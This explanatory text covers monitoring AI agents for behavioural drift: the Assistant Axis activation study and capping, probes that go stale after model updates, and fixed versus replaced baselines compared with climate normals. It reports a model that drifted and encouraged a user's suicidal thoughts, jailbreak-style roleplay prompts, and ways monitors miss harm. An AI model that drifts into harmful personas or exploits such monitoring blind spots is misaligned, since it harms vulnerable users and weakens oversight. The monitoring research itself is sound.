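Lu and colleagues applied the idea to the Assistant as a whole. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. A judge removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers and over 1,200 answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the average of the role averages.

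This direction was also close to the main direction along which the roles differed, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other.

To place a new answer on the axis, Lu and colleagues average its activations over all tokens and calculate the projection

*p* = *h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … ,

where *h* is the average activation and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. A higher *p* means a more Assistant-like answer.

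Suppose a model had only three activations. Its normal answers average (4, 1, 2) and its role-playing answers average (1, 1, −2). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Normal answers then have an average projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and role-playing answers average −1.0. A new answer with activations (2, 5, 1) has a projection of 2.0, so it has moved two-fifths of the way from normal toward role-playing. Its second activation has also jumped from 1 to 5, but that activation has zero weight in *v*, so the jump doesn't affect the projection.

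### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. The models mostly stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing tasks. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three ended much lower on the axis. Each model has its own scale, so distances can't be compared between models.

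In one longer conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The projection slowly fell, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

This drift differs from the refund agent's. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer was from the previous one. So the models were mainly responding to the latest message, though a user's messages also depend on the conversation so far. The models could also move back. Qwen began one conversation playing a broker of insider information and returned to the Assistant's range after the user asked enough practical questions.

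A refund agent's projections might therefore fall in a week when a lost shipment brings in many upset customers, even if the agent handles every refund correctly.

To test whether position on the axis predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns in which a model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The projection of the opening answer correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies, at 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Far from that end, the role mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally distant, but the demon complied more often. A low projection is a reason to look at an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is harmful.

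### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold models in place, a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, a program replaces the activations *h* at certain layers with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0),

where *τ* is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is already at least *τ*, nothing changes. Otherwise, the program adds just enough of *v* to raise it to *τ*. With *τ* = 4, the answer at (2, 5, 1) would move to (3.2, 5, 2.6), which has a projection of 4.0. The unusual second number would remain.

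Capping cut harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to do harm. Anthropic, the AI company that helped run the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so more than a quarter would still have worked with capping.

Overall ability hardly changed on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the value of *τ*, so results on new tests might be less favorable. None of the four tests involved an agent carrying out a long task. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models stopped encouraging delusions and suicidal thoughts.

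The best value of *τ* was close to the average projection of normal answers. Many normal answers fall below that average, so a monitor that used *τ* as its alarm limit would often raise false alarms. The shop would need a lower alarm limit and should read the projection before the cap raises it.

### A rolling average of projections

Reading activations does not prevent reference contamination. Suppose the refund agent's daily average projection starts at 4.0 and falls by 0.02 a day, with a daily noise of 0.2. These are the numbers from the skipped-check example divided by five, with the sign reversed, so a monitor with a 28-day rolling baseline misses the decline in the same way. By day 250, the average projection has fallen to −1.0, the average for role-playing answers, and the monitor has probably raised only a few scattered alarms.

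Comparing the agent with a baseline fixed at launch would reveal the decline within weeks, as it did for skipped checks. The improvement comes from keeping the baseline fixed, whether the monitor measures activations or actions.

Both the direction and the acceptable range must stay fixed. Suppose the shop recalculated the axis on day 250, using the agent's latest answers as the normal set. Those answers would have the same average on the old axis as the role-playing answers, so subtracting one set's average activations from the other's would leave no component along the old axis. The new axis would measure some other difference between the two sets.

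If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change, the same input produces practically the same activations. A slow fall in the projection must then come from a change in the agent's memory, instructions or customers. A fixed direction is well suited to detecting this kind of fall. If the fall comes from an update to the model, the direction may no longer be a valid reference.

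### After the model is retrained

Some evidence suggests that these directions survive training well. Lu and colleagues fed the finished Gemma model's answers to its base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. For every role, the two versions' average activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means they point in the same direction). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors from early stages of a model's training could still steer the finished model toward the same traits.

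However, a direction that steers a model well doesn't necessarily give accurate readings. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for changing it. Steering worked better with directions closer to a difference between two averages. The Assistant Axis is such a difference, so it may not be the best direction for a monitor.

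Tests of monitors after model updates have given worse results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to recognize things such as harmful requests and personal data, then froze the probes and updated the two models they read. After fine-tuning, the chance that a probe scores a positive example above a negative one fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Drops of that size occurred in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

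New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations, and the old probes had failed because the relevant direction had moved. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted recovering half of the lost performance as a repair.

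Even if the direction still works after the model changes, the acceptable range may need to be reset. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model with another public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

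| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | Chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in false alarms | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last column hardly changes, because the update moved the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together while the alarm limit stayed fixed. Duan's test for a stale probe uses only that column, so it would have passed all 18 comparisons.

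*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a probe for true statements was retrained after the model had learned to play a persona. The new probe had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, and both probes ranked statements almost identically. Yet swapping one probe for the other moved the average score by 0.40, more than the 0.32 caused by the change in the model.

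Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the limit. Doing the same for the Assistant Axis is riskier. Harmless prompts stay harmless when the model changes, so flagging more of them is an error, but a shift along the axis may reflect a real change in the model. If the updated refund agent averages 3.0 on stored requests where the old one averaged 4.0, either the scale has moved or the agent has become less like the Assistant. Treating 3.0 as normal would hide the second possibility, and only checking the agent's answers could show which happened.

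Harmful training may also distort the map of personas in a model's activations more than ordinary updates do. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that after such training, the activations of Qwen3-235B under different personas varied along fewer dimensions. An axis computed before that training might therefore separate the personas less clearly afterward. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which maps persona vectors in open-weight models, leaves open whether its map still holds after fine-tuning.

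### Harm that the axis doesn't measure

A refund agent can skip its second check while remaining polite, professional and entirely Assistant-like. The jump in the second number of the three-number example shows how this could happen inside the model, because a change at right angles to the axis doesn't affect the projection, however large it is. In Lu and colleagues' three models, the main directions of difference among personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers, but some could reflect carelessness about refunds.

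*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding by Drake and Eberstadt that whether fine-tuning draws on a misaligned persona depends partly on the training method. A monitor that tracks only that persona could miss a model that became harmful in another way.

Lu and colleagues saw little persona drift in coding conversations, which lasted at most 15 turns in their study. Ding and colleagues tested much longer coding sessions and judged the models by their answers instead of their activations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the conversation history did not reliably undo the drift. The two studies used different models and measures, so we can't tell whether the Assistant Axis would have shown the same change.

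### Access to the activations

Lu and colleagues needed models whose activations they could read, so they tested none of the frontier models of the time. They also tested no models trained to reason at length, and they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. A shop that rents a closed model usually receives only its text, so it can't calculate a projection. The provider can. Shire and Kim cite research that informed the use of probes against misuse in public versions of Google's Gemini. But the shop would depend on the provider to run the monitor and check it after each update.

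A shop using a closed model can still monitor the text. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for agents that doesn't need activations. Its drift test used 100 prompts written by hand, which is weak evidence of how the detector would perform over months of real work. Warning a model about detected drift improved its behavior only modestly, mainly by making it better at resisting false claims about earlier agreements.

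The table compares the two kinds of reference for the refund agent, assuming both are fixed. The entries are inferences from the evidence above, not results of a direct test.

| Change | Fixed record of actions | Fixed range on the Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skips more second checks but stays polite | Detects it, if someone recorded that check | Probably misses it |
| The agent tells a lonely customer that it is their only friend, and uses its usual tools | Misses it | Probably detects it |
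| More customers write in distress, and the agent handles them well | Probably raises no alarm | May raise a false alarm |
| The provider updates the model | Still valid, though the agent may behave differently | Needs checking before anyone relies on it |

The shop could avoid the false alarm in the third row by measuring the projection while copies of the agent work through the frozen requests. Every copy would receive the same messages, so the mood of that week's customers could affect the result only through the agent's memory or history.

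## Replacing a reference: bridge tests and climate normals

A fixed reference eventually goes out of date, which is the best argument against relying on one. The refund shop may replace its payment system, start selling new products or lose access to the model it launched with. It then needs a new reference, and the easiest one to record is the agent's current behavior, including any drift so far. If the shop replaced its reference this way twice a year, it would have a rolling baseline that moved in large steps.

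### Half a point at a time

Suppose the agent decides 95% of requests correctly at launch, and the shop accepts an update if it is at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the previous version. After 20 accepted updates, accuracy could be down to 85%. If the shop compared each update with the launch version instead, accuracy could not fall below 94.5%, ignoring statistical error.

Now suppose the shop replaces the reference after updates 5, 10 and 15, and lets each new reference be up to 0.5 points worse than the one it replaces. Update 20 can then be 0.5 points below the third replacement, which can be 1.5 points below the launch version.

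| Each update compared with | Largest permitted loss after 20 updates | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The version before it | 10 points | 85% |
| The launch version | 0.5 points | 94.5% |
| A reference replaced after every fifth update | 2 points | 93% |
| A reference replaced after every update | 10 points | 85% |

In the last row, the shop has a reference and tests every replacement, but it gets no more protection than a shop without one.

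### Two comparisons for every update

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools. Once an agent proposes an update, nobody may change it, and it must be tested on cases that were not used to develop it.

The update has to beat the current version by a set amount on at least one main goal, such as speed, and stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference on every protected ability, such as accuracy. The current version is the right comparison for gains because an update that beats only last year's agent isn't worth installing. The fixed reference keeps small losses from accumulating over successive updates.

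The procedure has a gap if the agent has two main goals, such as speed and politeness. One update could improve speed but reduce politeness, and the next could reduce speed while restoring only part of the lost politeness. To prevent this, the shop would have to list both goals as protected abilities too, which Lonkar's framework allows.

An update must also pass hard checks, such as limits on which tools it may use, and no test score can make up for failing one. The update then handles a limited share of the work before the shop adopts it permanently. If the trial goes badly, the shop can restore the old version, but it can't take back refunds that the agent has already paid.

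The scores usually come from an automated judge, which may overrate a particular update. A new version of the refund agent might write more polished explanations and get higher scores for the same decisions. Anchor items wouldn't reveal this, because they contain only old replies. Lonkar therefore has a trusted procedure, such as human review, score a separate sample of the new version's work to estimate the judge's bias. With all scores between 0 and 1, the update's cautious estimated effect is

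*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *b* − √(8 ln(1/*c*)/*m*).

Here *d* is the average difference between the two versions in the judge's scores on *n* cases, and *b* is the judge's average bias toward the update, measured on *m* other cases. The square-root terms allow for chance variation in these two estimates, and *e* and *c* are the permitted probabilities of error in them. For a protected ability with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the update passes only if *L* is at least −0.005.

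### Spending the allowance for error

An agent that proposes updates forever will eventually get a bad one past any test with a constant error rate. Lonkar avoids this by setting a total error budget α, such as 5%, and giving each test a smaller share than the one before. In the *j*th round of testing, with *R* metrics,

*e* = *c* = 3α/(π²*j*²*R*).

The first round gets 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total never exceeds α, however many updates the agent proposes.

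The round number never goes back to 1, even after a rejection or a change of reference. If the shop restarted it with each new reference, each of ten references could have its own 5% risk of a wrong acceptance. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be about 40%.

### Adding up the losses along a chain

Before a new reference replaces the old one, it has to pass a bridge test, a direct comparison of the two. The test uses fresh cases, takes the next share of the error budget and has its own tolerance, written ρ. Lonkar's theorem then limits the total loss since the first reference. It makes these assumptions:

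- All update tests and bridge tests share one error budget, and their samples are fresh, independent and representative.
- The current agent *A* has passed its test against the latest reference, with tolerance ε.
- Each of the *K* replacements has passed its bridge test, with tolerances ρ₀ to ρ_{K−1}.
- The metric and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout.

If *Q* is the average score under the trusted procedure and *A*₀ is the first reference, then with probability at least 1 − α,

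*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{K−1}).

The proof is addition. The agent's total change since *A*₀ is the sum of the changes from each reference to the next, plus the change from the last reference to the agent, and a test has limited the loss in each step.

The formula shows that a bridge test with the usual tolerance may achieve little. If the shop has already accepted the proposed reference as a version, it has passed a test against the old reference with a tolerance of 0.5 points. The bridge improves the guarantee only if it is stricter. A bridge tolerance of 0.1 points would limit the total loss in the example, which has three replacements, to 0.8 points instead of 2. The shop could also halve the tolerance at each replacement, so that the bridges together never permit a loss of more than twice the first bridge's tolerance.

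The assumption about tasks is a bigger problem, because a change in tasks is a common reason to replace a reference. If the shop starts selling gift cards, the launch version has no record of handling gift-card refunds. As Lonkar acknowledges, losses measured on different mixes of tasks don't simply add up. The shop could keep testing the old kinds of request along the existing chain and start a second chain for gift cards, but the first chain wouldn't show whether the second had a good starting point.

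### How many cases the tests need

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Lonkar calculates sample sizes for a 5% budget, three metrics and an update whose true effect is 10 points above the threshold. The first round needs 84,564 cases per metric, the tenth 158,247 and the hundredth 231,929. Four-fifths of these cases are used to measure the judge's bias. At 200 requests a day, the refund shop would need 14 months to collect enough new requests for the first round.

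A tolerance of half a point requires far more cases. An update exactly as good as the reference is then only 0.5 points above the threshold, and the number of cases needed scales with the inverse square of that distance. By the same formula, the first round would need about 34 million cases.

These figures assume the worst possible variation between cases, and Lonkar notes that methods using the measured variance can do better. Suppose a program can check every decision, so no judge needs calibrating, and one version is right and the other wrong on only 2% of requests. By a standard calculation, an equally good update would need about 9,300 cases to have an 80% chance of passing the first round. That is feasible for a shop of this size, but a bridge tolerance of 0.1 points would require 25 times as many. If the launch version still runs, continuing to test against it directly takes less work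 than adding a bridge.

Lonkar tested the acceptance rule only in simulation. Each of 3,000 campaigns considered ten updates, each equally likely to be 25 points better than the current version or 10 points worse. When the judge overrated updates by 25 points, a rule that ignored the judge's bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. The other three probably contained no harmful updates, since about one campaign in 1,024 would have none. Lonkar's rule accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 cases per sample it also failed to accept about a third of the good ones. With 20,000 cases per sample, it accepted all the good ones.

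When the calibration cases were unrepresentative, showing a bias of 5 points when the true bias was 25, the rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. The simulation never replaced a reference, and none of its updates changed a protected ability, so only the proof supports the bound on a chain.

### Climate normals

Weather services have been replacing references for much longer. A climate normal is an average of temperature, rainfall or another measurement, usually over 30 years. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets the rules for its member countries. Its guidelines explain that normals have two uses, predicting the conditions people should expect and providing a benchmark for measuring change (WMO, 2017).

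In a stable climate, one period can serve both for prediction and as a benchmark. When the climate is warming, a recent period predicts better but a benchmark has to stay fixed, so WMO keeps two periods. The standard normal covers the latest 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0, and moves forward every ten years. The period 1961–1990 remains the fixed reference for long-term change, though countries may still improve their figures for those years as they recover old records.

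The current standard normal covers 1991–2020. According to WMO (2023), people use such normals to forecast peak energy demand and to decide which crops to plant and when. WMO uses a third period, 1850–1900, for the Paris Agreement's temperature targets.

| Climate baseline | Question it answers | Similar question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2020, replaced every ten years | What weather should a farmer expect? | What does the agent usually do now? |
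| 1961–1990, kept permanently | How much has the climate changed? | How far has the agent moved since launch? |
| 1850–1900, used for the Paris targets | How close is warming to the agreed limits? | Is the agent within a limit that someone has set? |

The choice of baseline greatly affects the reported warming. In 2025, Africa was about 0.51 °C warmer than its 1991–2020 average, according to WMO's *Extreme weather and climate events impact millions in Africa in 2025*. Relative to 1961–1990, the figure was 1.21 °C, according to The Washington Informer. The newer baseline therefore leaves out more than half of the warming since the earlier period.

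The updated normal also behaves like a rolling baseline. TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data* reports that the global temperature in January 2021 was 0.24 °C above the 1991–2020 average and 0.43 °C above the 1981–2010 average. The update therefore raised the January normal by 0.19 °C. If warming continued at that pace, a typical January would stay about 0.3 to 0.5 °C above the normal in use, however hot the planet became. This does no harm as long as people use the updated normal for planning and compare temperatures with 1961–1990 to judge the trend.

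Climate scientists can convert between baselines easily because they keep the old measurements. The conversion changes every global January figure in a given dataset by the same 0.19 °C. An agent's old scores can be converted this way only if the test and the judge haven't changed, so the shop should also keep the old version of the agent in working order, along with its tools and test cases.

Weather services need something closer to a bridge test when they replace an instrument. If a station moves from a town to an airport, its readings may jump even though the weather hasn't changed. WMO's guidelines describe a period of overlapping data from both sites as desirable and call for a check even when a new automatic station stands beside the old one. Sometimes no adjustment is good enough. At many older stations, observers estimated wind speed by eye on the Beaufort scale, and those records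 are very difficult to merge with instrument readings. The shop may also find that no adjustment is good enough if a new judge ranks replies in a different order from the old one.

### Who approves the change

Neither method determines whether a change is legitimate. Lonkar's theorem holds for a tolerance of 50 points as well as for 0.5. Someone has to choose the tolerances and the protected abilities before testing begins, and Lonkar assigns this to a governance authority separate from whatever proposes the updates. At the refund shop, that could be the person who decides on exceptions to the 5% limit, because a replaced reference can be used to excuse a decline as easily as NASA's waivers were.

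In 2015, the World Meteorological Congress publicly adopted the present system of climate normals. Weather services had been using different baselines, which made their comparisons inconsistent, as PreventionWeb reported when a WMO commission proposed the system. The Congress had an easier decision than the shop does, because nobody uses the normal to set a limit on warming, so moving it to 1991–2020 doesn't declare the extra warming acceptable. When the shop replaces a protected reference, it accepts the new version's losses, and each later update may lose up to its tolerance on top of them.

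Like WMO, the shop could decide separately when to update the baseline for everyday alarms and when to replace the reference for protected abilities. Staff could update the baseline on a schedule, with few formalities. Replacing the reference would require a bridge test and a named person's approval, and reports would keep showing how far the agent had moved from the launch version for as long as that version could run.

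### Whether the first reference was good

Bridge tests can't make up for a poor first reference. If the launch version decided only 70% of requests correctly, the theorem with three half-point bridges guarantees 68%. Lonkar says the result doesn't show that the first reference was good. The theorem also covers only averages of the listed abilities. In 10,000 refunds, a loss of 0.5 points means 50 more wrong decisions, and the bound is the same whether each costs the shop $5 or $5,000. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare but severe failures.

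According to WMO's guidelines, 30 years became the standard length for a climate reference period mainly because only 30 years of data were available at the time. The years 1961–1990 were already warmer than the preindustrial climate, so comparing with them leaves out the earlier warming. An older period leaves out less of the warming, but its measurements are worse. The guidelines mention nineteenth-century thermometers in non-standard shelters, whose readings aren't comparable with modern ones. The refund shop may have to make a similar choice between the agent's first week, when it had formed few habits, and a later month, when staff checked far more of its decisions.
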